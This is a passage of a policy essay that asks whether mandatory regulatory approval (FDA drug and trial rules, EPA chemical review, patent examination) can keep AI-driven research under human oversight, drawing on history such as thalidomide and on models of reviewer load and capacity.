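# Whether mandatory approval can keep AI-driven research under lasting human oversight

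## What an approval gate is and what lasting oversight would require

An approval gate is a rule that forbids an activity or a sale until a regulator has reviewed evidence and either given permission or let a deadline pass. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. Similar rules cover medical devices, aircraft and new industrial chemicals, and most rich countries have their own versions.

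Congress created the American approval gates between the 1920s and the 1970s, when people did all the research that preceded approval. AI systems now propose more molecules, materials and experiments than any research staff could, and often plan or run the tests as well. This gives the gates a second purpose, which is to keep AI-driven research under human oversight. If people can check only a fraction of what AI systems produce, regulatory approval may be one of the few steps at which an accountable person still has to look at the evidence and can say no. Whether the gates can serve this purpose for long depends on how they work, and they differ more than their shared name suggests.

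### The parts of an approval gate

Each gate has a trigger, the act that needs permission. A drug developer passes two gates, filing an investigational new drug application (IND) before first giving the drug to people in a trial and a marketing application before selling it. Earlier work needs neither. FDA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application*, exempt drugs meant solely for tests in glassware or laboratory animals if the developer follows the shipping requirements. For chemicals, the trigger is commercial manufacture or import, and the statute on new chemicals in the U.S. Code also exempts small quantities for research.

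The burden of proof varies a good deal, but for a marketing application it lies on the applicant. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires FDA to refuse a drug if the tests are inadequate, the results fail to show safety, or there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. Proving that the drug works calls for "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including trials in people. FDA may accept one such trial if other evidence confirms it.

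The IND stage is more favourable to the sponsor. The sponsor must supply laboratory and animal findings, manufacturing details and a trial plan, but FDA needs a reason to stop the trial, such as an unreasonable and significant risk to participants or too little information to assess the risk. A chemical company has the lightest burden. Its premanufacture notice (PMN), the filing under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), need contain only what the company already holds, knows or can reasonably find out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must judge the risk from that, and must restrict or prohibit the chemical if the information is insufficient.

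Under express approval, an applicant must wait until the regulator says yes, whereas tacit approval lets the applicant go ahead if the regulator has not objected by a deadline. The IND uses tacit approval. A trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives the file unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", and FDA acknowledged in its 1987 explanation of the rule, the *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, that this gives reviewers "little time to decide". Later trials under the same IND may start without the 30-day wait, once the sponsor has filed the plan and an ethics board has approved it. After a hold, however, the sponsor needs express approval, so the trial stays stopped until FDA lifts the hold, even if the agency overruns its own 30-day limit for replying.

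A drug marketing application requires express approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, FDA has up to 60 days to check that the file is complete enough to review and 180 days for the review itself, but the drug cannot go on sale just because FDA is late. New chemicals moved from default approval to express approval in 2016. Before then, a company could start production when the review period ended unless EPA had acted. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, about 20 percent of submissions received a risk determination, and EPA dropped the other 80 percent from review and let them go to market. EPA must now make a determination on every notice. If it misses the 90-day deadline, which it can extend by up to 90 days, it refunds the fee, but the company must still wait for the determination.

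This difference determines how a gate fails when it has too few reviewers. A tacit gate lets unexamined work through, while an express gate builds up a queue. The queue is safer at first, but it gives everyone waiting a reason to lobby for quicker or shallower review.

Most regulators also keep some power over what they have approved. FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, after notice and a hearing, if new evidence shows danger or undermines the proof of benefit. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval at once, and may not delegate that power. Companies can challenge a refusal or withdrawal in a federal appeals court within 60 days, though the court must accept FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

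Devices and aircraft follow variations of the express model. FDA clears most of the devices it reviews because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the checking of a new aircraft to the manufacturer's staff.

| US gate | Trigger | Who must show what | Who decides | If the regulator is silent | Powers afterwards | Main European difference |
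|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial (IND) | First use in people | Sponsor: laboratory and animal data, manufacturing details, trial plan | FDA, plus an ethics board | Trial may start after 30 days | Clinical hold, termination | Each trial needs an authorisation, which rests on a lead country's written assessment |
| Drug sale (marketing application) | Sale | Applicant: controlled trials showing safety and effect | FDA | No sale | Withdrawal, emergency suspension | The European Medicines Agency assesses, the European Commission decides |
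| Medical device | Sale, except for exempt low-risk types | Maker: similarity to a marketed device (the 510(k) route) or, for the riskiest types, safety and effectiveness | FDA | No sale | Recall, ban, withdrawal | Private "notified bodies" certify most devices above the lowest risk class |
| Aircraft | New design (type certificate) | Maker: tests and analysis against airworthiness standards | FAA, partly through the maker's staff | No certificate | Mandatory repairs, grounding | The EU's aviation agency generally also approves the maker's design organisation as a whole |
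| New chemical (PMN) | Commercial manufacture or import | Maker: existing information, from which EPA judges the risk | EPA | No manufacture | Restrictions, rules on new uses | Makers register safety data and may start after three weeks without an objection |

### AI-driven research and the route to the public

In AI-driven research, AI systems generate the hypotheses, designs or candidates, and often plan or run the tests, while people choose or check only some of them. A chemist who uses software to refine a molecule is not doing AI-driven research, because the ideas still come from the chemist.

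Drug design is the obvious example. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic unveiled a model with the promise of tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster, then withdrew it for a time amid a dispute with the federal government, as Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi recount in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. Filing counts are firmer evidence than promises about speed. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting, according to Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*. The surge suggests what AI can do to an office whose applications anyone can draft at a desk, but it is a poor guide to what will happen at FDA, because a drug application needs years of trials behind it.

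Suppose an AI system designs a molecule to treat a lung disease. It may score millions of structures on a computer, and nobody has to approve any of them. A laboratory, perhaps a largely robotic one, then makes the best few dozen and tests them in cells and animals. These tests still don't need the FDA's permission, although animal-welfare rules may require a committee to approve the animal work.

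The drug rules first require a human decision when the company files an IND. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the filing must identify the individuals who evaluated the laboratory results and concluded that a trial would be reasonably safe, and must give their qualifications. An AI system could draft every page, but named people must have reached that conclusion. An ethics board must then approve the trial, and the participants must consent, with narrow exceptions. A named investigator, who must also be an individual, directs the dosing. FDA also examines the file, but no FDA official has to approve anything, because the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a hold.

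Drug trials usually start with 20 to 80 people and end with several hundred to several thousand. The company needs FDA's explicit approval only when it wants to sell the drug. Doctors then decide which patients should get it, sometimes for uses that FDA never reviewed.

### Six tests of durable oversight

People can sign all of these documents without understanding them. Lasting human oversight requires that accountable people understand what they approve and can refuse it, and that the arrangement survives growth in volume, commercial pressure and better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI companies' own research, uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. It distinguishes the ability to oversee from the oversight that takes place, since an organisation with enough experts and tools may still skip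 the work to save money. Six tests help to locate the gap in approval gates.

*Coverage* means that the risky act needs permission. A gate lacks it when harm can arise before permission is required, for instance in the laboratory work that both the drug and the chemical rules exempt, or when a developer can bring the result to the public by a route without a gate.

Naito expresses *capacity* as a relation between V, the number of submissions in a period, L, the reviewer time each one needs, and C, the reviewer time available. The product V × L is the supervisory load, and proper review is possible only while V × L ≤ C. An office that receives 500 files needing 100 hours each has a load of 50,000 hours. With 40,000 hours of staff time, it must leave a fifth of the files unread or read all of them less carefully. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, with patents, courts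 and peer review as examples, but the same calculation applies to any agency that has to read what it receives. The load can exceed capacity even without AI. EPA says that having to make a determination on every notice raised its workload about fivefold, and on 1 June 2026 it had a backlog of 571 new-chemical submissions, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

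Reviewers with enough hours may still lack *comprehension*, the ability to follow the evidence well enough to catch a serious error. If they complete a review but could not have caught such an error, the review is nominal. This is hard to see from outside. If each of V submissions contains an error with probability p, and reviewers detect an error with probability d, then on average they catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). The agency knows only about the errors it catches, so when d falls, its record can look better while the harm grows. Patent examination offers some evidence that reviewers with less time become more lenient. In research that Naito cites, examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted had lower average validity.

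Reviewers do not always need to understand the AI system's own reasoning. They can judge a drug by a well-run trial without knowing why a model picked the molecule. Not understanding the model becomes a problem when its output replaces part of the trial. In that case Epstein and Niazi, in their Petrie-Flom Center essay, want reviewers to see the model's training data, assumptions and failure modes.

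*Independence* requires that the reviewer not rely on the applicant's judgment. The drug statute directs FDA to issue guidance to its reviewers on bias and conflicts of interest, but this addresses individual reviewers, not the agency as a whole. An agency can fail through regulatory capture, in which it drifts towards serving the industry it regulates instead of the public. Delegating part of the checking to the applicant's employees or a third party can also weaken independence, even if everyone involved is honest. AI could weaken it further if the applicant and reviewer rely on the same model and share its blind spots.

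Someone must also have the *power to refuse*, in practice as well as on paper. Lawmakers have begun to demand this for AI systems. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a designated person must be able to override a high-risk system's output, and a Malaysian proposal that would require human reviewers to have both the authority and the competence to overrule. Product regulators have had the authority to refuse for decades, but outright refusals can be rare. EPA completed 2,267 cases on new chemicals and new uses between June 2016 and April 2025. It cleared 777 without restrictions and 1,001 with them, companies withdrew 466, and EPA blocked 23, some of them only until the company produced more data. The low number of refusals does not prove that EPA is weak, since a restriction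 or a withdrawal can serve the same purpose. It is more troubling that ten of the 23 refusals date from fiscal year 2024 and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those ten. A regulator that expects to lose in court, or to face a minister's anger, may stop refusing.

*Persistence under pressure* is the hardest to judge because it concerns the future. A gate can fail it even if the statute doesn't change, because the evidence behind each approval can get weaker. In 2026 FDA opened a pilot programme to review parts of an IND as they arrive, and revised its draft guidance on when a single pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence can be enough. The agency maintains that the pilot keeps its safety standards, and a quicker review is not necessarily a worse one. Still, Epstein and Niazi expect companies to push for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional trial of effectiveness.

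### Four views and the questions that divide them

People disagree over which of these tests the gates will pass. Some expect the gates to hold because a model's prediction cannot replace evidence from patients or test flights, and agencies can make an applicant without that evidence wait. Others expect AI to increase submissions faster than agencies can add competent reviewers, until approval becomes a formality. Critics of the gates argue that they already do too much harm by delaying treatments and leading developers to abandon products, and that AI strengthens the case for loosening them. Still others think the dispute focuses on the wrong stage, because the gates check products and the gravest risks may come from research that needs nobody's permission.

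Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on factual questions. How much AI-generated work reaches a regulator, and how much fails in the laboratory first? When filings exceed capacity, do agencies miss their deadlines or read less carefully? Have faster reviews let more harmful products through? How often do companies win over the regulator or find a way around it? If reviewers use AI to keep up, does any person still understand what the agency approves? Does the danger come mainly from what companies sell, or from what laboratories do before anyone has to file?

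## The view that approval gates will hold

People who expect the gates to hold argue that regulators can make applicants wait, even if regulators can't work as fast as AI systems. A company with a thousand promising molecules has nothing to sell until it shows that at least one of them is safe and works, and it can't show this with software alone. The argument has four premises: the applicant bears the burden of proof, a prediction is not proof, computing cannot eliminate the time that physical tests take, and companies want access to the market enough to comply.

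### What the applicant must prove

A regulator can refuse a drug without showing that it is harmful. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the file, refused to approve it, although she did not know then that it caused birth defects. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, she objected to the small amount of clinical evidence and above all to the lack of data on long-term toxicity. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her view that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs". A large number of applications does not change this, because each one still fails if the evidence is missing. The argument is much weaker for new chemicals, whose makers have to prove far less.

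In their August 2026 essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Epstein and Niazi discuss what counts as evidence. They point out that most drugs that enter human testing fail, and that a molecule that looks elegant on a screen may miss its target, help only a narrow group of patients or prove impossible to manufacture reliably. They want FDA to state which uncertainty each evidence requirement is meant to resolve and to accept whatever resolves it, including validated models and smaller studies, so not every drug would need the same trials. They say FDA should insist on a randomised trial if only that can settle the matter.

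They illustrate the rule with two kinds of drug. A biosimilar is a near copy of a complex biological medicine, and laboratory instruments can often compare it with the original so closely that a new trial of effectiveness adds little. Their other example is a hypothetical Alzheimer's drug, the first of its class, aimed at a mechanism that nobody has shown to alter the disease. A model may predict with confidence that the molecule hits its target, but only a trial can show whether hitting the target helps patients.

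The biosimilar example relies less on prediction than it may seem to, because the original drug was tested in patients and physical measurements justify applying that evidence to the copy. A drug with a new mechanism has no such evidence to draw on, so the rule would require the most evidence for the novel drugs that AI systems are supposed to make plentiful. The rule's weak point is that someone must judge how much uncertainty remains. As models improve, sponsors will argue that more questions are already settled, and reviewers will have to assess the model before they can disagree. Epstein and Niazi therefore want developers to test such models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models, and they want monitoring to continue after approval.

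### Time and the market

Drug development now takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose discovery takes four years, and testing and approval take eight. If AI made discovery ten times faster but left the rest unchanged, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4. Even instant discovery would leave eight. Much of the time for testing and approval is spent waiting for effects to appear in a body. Toxicologists who want to know what two years of exposure does to a rat have to wait two years. Aircraft development also requires physical tests, since a pilot eventually has to fly the new aircraft.

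But P also includes recruitment, paperwork and rules about which results count, and people can change those. The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in such as tumour shrinkage, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. More than one in ten new drug approvals since 1992 relied on a surrogate, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. A long test also doesn't limit how many products companies can test at once. If they could find enough patients and clinics, they could run a thousand eight-year programmes side by side and have all the results in the same year.

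Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change, more than AI capability, to set the pace of AI's effects on society. In medicine, for example, they agree that the bottleneck is clinical trials, not discovery, but they object that people often end the discussion there. They call this "only the *starting point* of analysis" and want to ask next whether drug testing can become faster, for instance through simulation. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. Their essay therefore supports the prediction that change will be slower than AI companies expect, but it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on trials to stay as slow as they are, because Kapoor and colleagues want that bottleneck eased.

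Companies put up with all this because they cannot sell without it. In *Reputation and Power*, his history of FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) stresses that FDA is unusual because it can keep a drug off the market, whereas most agencies can only fine a company or seize its goods once the product is on sale. Foreign firms comply as well, because drug companies make so much of their profit in the United States. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise finds that companies have most reason to comply just before market entry and that FDA's power drops significantly afterwards. That power also depends on how much companies can earn in the US market. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter predicted that it would decline as other countries' drug markets grew.

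### The 1962 amendments

The American approval gate for drugs did not always work as the four premises require. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law did not generally require evidence that the drug worked. An application also took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, as Kelsey did when she held up thalidomide by demanding more data.

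In October 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies abroad, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which added a requirement for substantial evidence of effectiveness and replaced tacit approval with express approval. The amendments also let FDA supervise trials more closely, required informed consent from most participants, and made companies report side effects after approval.

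Once drugs had to be proven effective, companies needed an accepted way to prove it, as the physician Mikkael Sekeres explains in Undark's *How Tragedy Changed the FDA* (2026). According to the FDA's history, many companies set up rigorous research programmes for the first time, including controlled trials. The FDA has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but the review of older drugs that Congress ordered at the same time offers some stronger evidence.

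About 4,000 drugs that FDA had cleared as safe between 1938 and 1962 were still on the market. From 1966 to 1969, thirty panels of six experts examined some 3,400 formulations and found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. After further data, hearings and lawsuits, FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs from 1938 to 1962 were ineffective. Some of these may have helped patients, because a drug could fail simply for lacking substantial evidence that it worked. Even so, companies had sold hundreds of drugs for years without good evidence that they worked, and produced that evidence only when the law required it.

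### Why the veto lasted

Carpenter attributes the survival of FDA's veto to the agency's reputation, meaning the beliefs that different audiences hold about it. Patients may see it as a protector, while companies see it as a police officer. In *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), a review of Carpenter's book, former FDA official Henry Miller lists the components of reputation as whether the agency gets decisions right, has the necessary expertise, follows proper procedure and behaves morally. A good reputation makes it risky for politicians and companies to attack the agency's powers, and using those powers well strengthens the reputation.

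Carpenter prefers this account to the simpler views that FDA merely served the drug industry or merely obstructed it. The industry and the American Medical Association often opposed FDA's new powers, which is hard to explain if FDA merely served the industry. FDA was also more flexible with drugs for HIV and cancer than it would have been if it had merely obstructed the industry.

In the Pharmaceutical Executive interview, Carpenter also says that companies abandon apparently profitable compounds in the middle stage of human trials because they expect FDA to refuse them. These decisions seldom make the news, so a count of formal refusals understates the veto's effect. FDA also has what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the power to shape the methods and vocabulary of research. Its officials established the three-phase system of clinical trials, which other countries then copied.

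Together these powers force companies to produce knowledge. The FDA decides what counts as adequate evidence, and a company that wants to sell a drug must pay for studies to provide it and hand over the data. FDA staff then analyse the data themselves and sometimes disagree with the company's conclusions. AI Now Institute, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

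Miller, who spent about fifteen years at the FDA, gives a less flattering reason for its caution. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a congressional investigation and the end of a career, but hardly anyone notices when an official delays a good drug. Miller considers this imbalance a serious defect, yet it is also a reason to expect reviewers to keep refusing approval when they are unsure, whatever the public thinks of the agency.

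Carpenter and Miller also disagree about whether FDA's power has grown. Carpenter thinks FDA intimidated the industry until the early 1990s and has since lost much of its power, and he links the decline to a rightward shift in politics. Miller thinks its power has grown, and cites new authority to dictate drug labels and to require trials after approval. Both could be partly right, since an agency can gain legal powers while losing the reputation it needs to use them. Carpenter's account is more worrying for the view that approval gates will hold, because a veto that depends on reputation can weaken without any change in the law.

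### Slow is not the same as controlled

Even if approval slows AI-driven research, people may not be in control of it. FDA never approved thalidomide, but Americans took it anyway. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962, companies could distribute experimental drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as they labelled them as experimental. Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors, and nearly 20,000 patients received it, without FDA's knowledge. When the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, Merrell warned only the 37 American doctors listed in its application, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, believed that the company had told everyone who needed to know. FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States linked to the drug.

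The delay still mattered a great deal. While the application was pending, Kelsey read a British report of nerve damage in long-term users, and then news of birth defects arrived from Europe. The delay gave regulators control because new information came in and a competent person with the authority to refuse the application read it. An agency with a backlog only delays a drug, because its reviewers learn nothing about the drug while the file sits unopened.

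Some of Kelsey's information existed only because Europeans were already taking thalidomide, and regulators should not count on that kind of warning. Trials and laboratory tests have to provide it instead, but they can miss the harm that matters. A physical test is better than a prediction only if it can reveal the danger. Helen Taussig, the American cardiologist who investigated the European cases, called for tests on pregnant animals. But *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

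Even a well-run approval gate gives people little more than a veto. Reviewers can reject a drug that a company submits, but they have no say in which molecules an AI system considered or which diseases it worked on.

### Capacity and political will

The view also depends on having enough competent reviewers, or at least on an agency being able to let the queue grow when it has too few. Epstein and Niazi themselves warn that AI-generated candidates may soon arrive faster than FDA's infrastructure was built to handle. Even FDA's review of older drugs, which covered a fixed stock of products, was not 98 percent complete until 1984.

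More reviewers would not solve every problem of volume, because trials make mistakes too. Let π be the share of tested drugs that work, w the chance that a working drug passes its trial and a the chance that a useless one does. The share of passing drugs that are useless is then

a(1 − π) / [a(1 − π) + wπ].

The number of drugs cancels out, so volume alone does not worsen this share, but a lower proportion of working candidates does. Suppose w is 90 percent and a is 2.5 percent, both common in trial design. If 100 drugs enter trials and half of them work, 45 good drugs pass along with about one useless one. If AI systems fill the trials with 1,000 drugs of which only a tenth work, 90 good drugs pass along with 22 or 23 useless ones, a fifth of the total. Requiring success in a second independent trial would cut the useless ones to fewer than one, but would also reject about nine good drugs.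 AI might equally raise the share of candidates that work, which would make a single trial more trustworthy. In either case, how well approval screens out useless drugs depends on how much evidence regulators demand, which politicians can change.

Politics favoured stricter rules in 1962 only after a disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 but could not get a bill through. *Time* magazine reported on thalidomide twice in early 1962, to little effect. The historian Cheryl Warsh told Scientific American that supporters of the bill then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug to the *Washington Post*. The paper ran it on the front page in July, and both houses of Congress passed the amendments unanimously within three months.

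Lawmakers have since also pushed the other way. Kapczynski's *Dangerous Times* (2018) describes state "right-to-try" laws meant to give seriously ill patients experimental drugs with less FDA control. It also describes a federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, that urges FDA to approve drugs on less evidence without giving it significant new tools to obtain better data later. Over half of the products that FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 had at least one special designation or used a faster route. The figure shows that Congress and FDA can change what they require for approval while keeping approval mandatory. Standards have not necessarily collapsed, because many of those drugs were for rare or serious diseases, where patients may reasonably accept more uncertainty.

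Politicians can also intervene in a single decision. Carpenter criticises an FDA commissioner for overruling the agency's consensus that a morning-after pill should be sold without prescription. Miller agrees, and adds that the FDA approved a female condom of doubtful merit after the health secretary told it delay was unacceptable.

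## The view that submissions will outgrow human review

If AI makes applications easy to write, their number may grow faster than agencies can train reviewers. Reviewers would still sign approvals, but they would have too little time for each file to catch serious errors. Naito gives the most developed version of this argument, which covers institutions that meet four conditions: mistakes can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can settle whether a submission is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit. The main examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Drug regulators clearly meet the first three conditions, but it is much less clear that anyone may submit to them.

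### When load overtakes capacity

The argument builds on the condition V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. An office can catch up after a bad month, but if the load stays above capacity, it never catches up and review becomes nominal. Naito's earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), explains why the overload might persist: people remain legally liable for what they approve, biology limits how much they can read, and economic pressure pushes AI output past that limit.

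Better AI does not necessarily reduce L. Reviewers have to work out what kind of claim a passage makes, judge whether it is sound, and act on that judgment, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. More accurate submissions mainly shorten the judging, partly because reviewers stop looking hard for rare errors. Reviewers still have to do the other two steps for every submission.

To see when load overtakes capacity, suppose that load starts at W₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, so that after t years it is W₀(1 + g)^t. Both V and L contribute to g. If volume grows by 20 percent a year and the time per submission by 10 percent, load grows by 32 percent, because 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. Capacity starts at C₀ and grows each year by a fixed fraction a of its original size, which makes it C₀(1 + at) after t years. An office that starts with 100 reviewers and adds ten a year has a = 0.1. Load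 catches up when

W₀(1 + g)^t = C₀(1 + at).

Let s = C₀/W₀ be the initial slack, so that s = 2 describes an office with twice the capacity it needs. Dividing both sides by W₀ gives

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at),

and taking logarithms gives

t = [ln s + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g).

If staff numbers are growing, t appears on both sides and the equation must be solved numerically. It has exactly one solution whenever s is above 1 and g is above zero. The logarithm of load rises in a straight line, while the logarithm of capacity rises more and more slowly, so load eventually overtakes capacity, however much slack the office had.

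With a fixed staff, a = 0 and the formula reduces to t = ln s / ln(1 + g). Doubling capacity adds ln 2 to the numerator. At 30 percent annual growth, that adds ln 2 / ln 1.3 years, or about 2.6. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in load would add only 11.4 years. The table shows how long an office has under different responses if load initially grows at 30 percent a year.

| Response | Load starts at half of capacity | Load starts at a tenth of capacity |
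|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Add a tenth of the original staff every year | 3.9 years | 11.7 years |
| Double the staff at once | 5.3 years | 11.4 years |
| Halve load growth to 15 percent | 5.0 years | 16.5 years |
| Stop load growth | No overload | No overload |

Each doubling of a fixed staff adds 2.6 years, whereas halving the growth rate of submissions multiplies the remaining time by almost 1.9. The office that starts half full gains slightly more from doubling its staff than from halving growth, but its next doubling would require twice as many recruits and again add only 2.6 years. To last 20 years by hiring alone, it would need about 95 times its original staff. Naito therefore wants to limit growth as well as add reviewers.

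Hiring could keep pace only if review capacity grew by as large a percentage each year as the review load. AI tools might make this possible if they raised reviewers' output year after year, but Naito expects the gain to have a limit and argues that people would have to check the AI's work.

### Preprints, patents and grants

The best evidence of compound growth comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable and in the right category. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit, Boboris reported that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and 40 percent a year over the last two. The September 2026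 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI. Naito cites research on more than two million preprints, which found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background.

In October 2025 arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the review articles were little more than an "annotated bibliography". Since 1 October 2026 the site has also limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a "stopgap". theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon that rejected papers count towards the limit. Papers that a co-author submits do not, so the academic blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations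 to get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. It is too early to tell whether the author cap slowed growth, but it did not reduce the number of submissions.

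Rising volume does not prove that review has become a formality, but there is a worrying sign in formal peer review. In another study that Naito cites, about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Checking whether a cited paper exists is easy, so the reviewers presumably didn't try, though reviewers may not have checked references before AI either.

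Japanese patent filings, by contrast, surged in a single month. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) confirms the December 2025 surge. Patent filings rose about 17 percent in 2025, to 358,313, but practically all of the increase came in December. Combined filings for patents and utility models, a simpler form of protection, were level with 2024 over the first eleven months and below the previous year's from July to October. A spike like this can overwhelm an office, but it is not compound growth. If it doesn't recur, the office may be able to handle it with temporary staff or a longer queue.

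Japanese examiners may never see many of the December applications, because the patent office examines an application only after a separate request, which costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, waiting times for a first response saw no major change in 2025, though that year's figures could hardly reflect a surge in December. The monthly totals also don't show whether thousands of applicants or a few large companies filed the extra applications, which matters because a limit per applicant would be far more effective against a few large filers.

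Patent figures from other countries are mixed. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports that applications worldwide rose by 6 percent in 2025 to 3.9 million, the fastest growth in nearly a decade, and that India's rose by 37.5 percent. U.S. applications fell by 9 percent, to the lowest level since 2019, according to Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so if the U.S. figure counts published applications rather than new filings, it may reflect little of the latest AI tools' effect. The worldwide increase is far below the 30 percent in the worked example.

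The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, capped submissions before seeing that kind of growth. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH said it introduced the cap because some investigators were "submitting large numbers of applications", as quoted in the University of Illinois Chicago's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. One investigator submitted more than 40 in a single round, according to *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (Almeida, 2026), which cites NIH's notice. The cap affects only 1.3 percent of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*. NIH was therefore dealing with a few extremely prolific applicants, a much easier problem than growth across the whole field.

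NIH's cap looks harder to evade than arXiv's because, according to Ohio State University, it also covers investigators who lead a project jointly. NIH also refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed". UMass Lowell explains that if NIH detects AI use after an award, it may disallow costs or terminate the grant. The ban on AI-developed applications is harder to enforce than the cap because NIH can count applications but can't reliably tell whether AI wrote them. In one test that Naito cites, widely used AI detectors wrongly classified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated.

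### Less time for each file

A heavier load would matter less if hurried reviewers made the same decisions as unhurried ones. The US patent office is a good place to check, because it gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through several promotions. Comparing examiners with their own earlier records reduces the risk of mistaking differences in examiners' leniency for an effect of time.

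Each promotion cuts a patent examiner's allotted hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, Wasserman told the US Senate in written answers. Examiners in the highest grade therefore get about half as long as those in the lowest. In data covering 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at grade 7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

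Experience doesn't seem to explain why promoted examiners are more lenient. They have been in the job longer, but Frakes and Wasserman found that an examiner's grant rate falls with time spent in the same grade, which suggests that experience makes examiners stricter. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners may gradually learn to work with less time. If so, reviewers can adapt to some loss of time, at least when the cut is modest and they have a few years to adjust.

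Granting more patents is not necessarily a mistake. The claim that hurried examiners grant invalid patents assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. That assumption is plausible, and patents granted after promotions are less valid on average, which supports it.

The patent results may not apply equally to every regulator. American law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot give reasons for rejecting it must grant the patent, and a lack of time favours approval. With a drug marketing application, FDA can withhold approval until its reviewers have finished, although hurried reviewers can still overlook a flaw in evidence that appears complete. An application to begin a drug trial is more like a patent application, because the trial can go ahead if FDA does not object in time.

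### A cap on what reviewers accept

Naito proposes to limit reviewers' workload without screening submissions for quality, since human screeners would use up the time that the limit is meant to protect and AI screeners would make errors. Under the proposal, called Flow-by-Flow, an institution fixes the total time that reviewers spend in each period, for example 100 hours a week. Reviewers take submissions in order, examine each one properly and leave any they don't reach for the next period.

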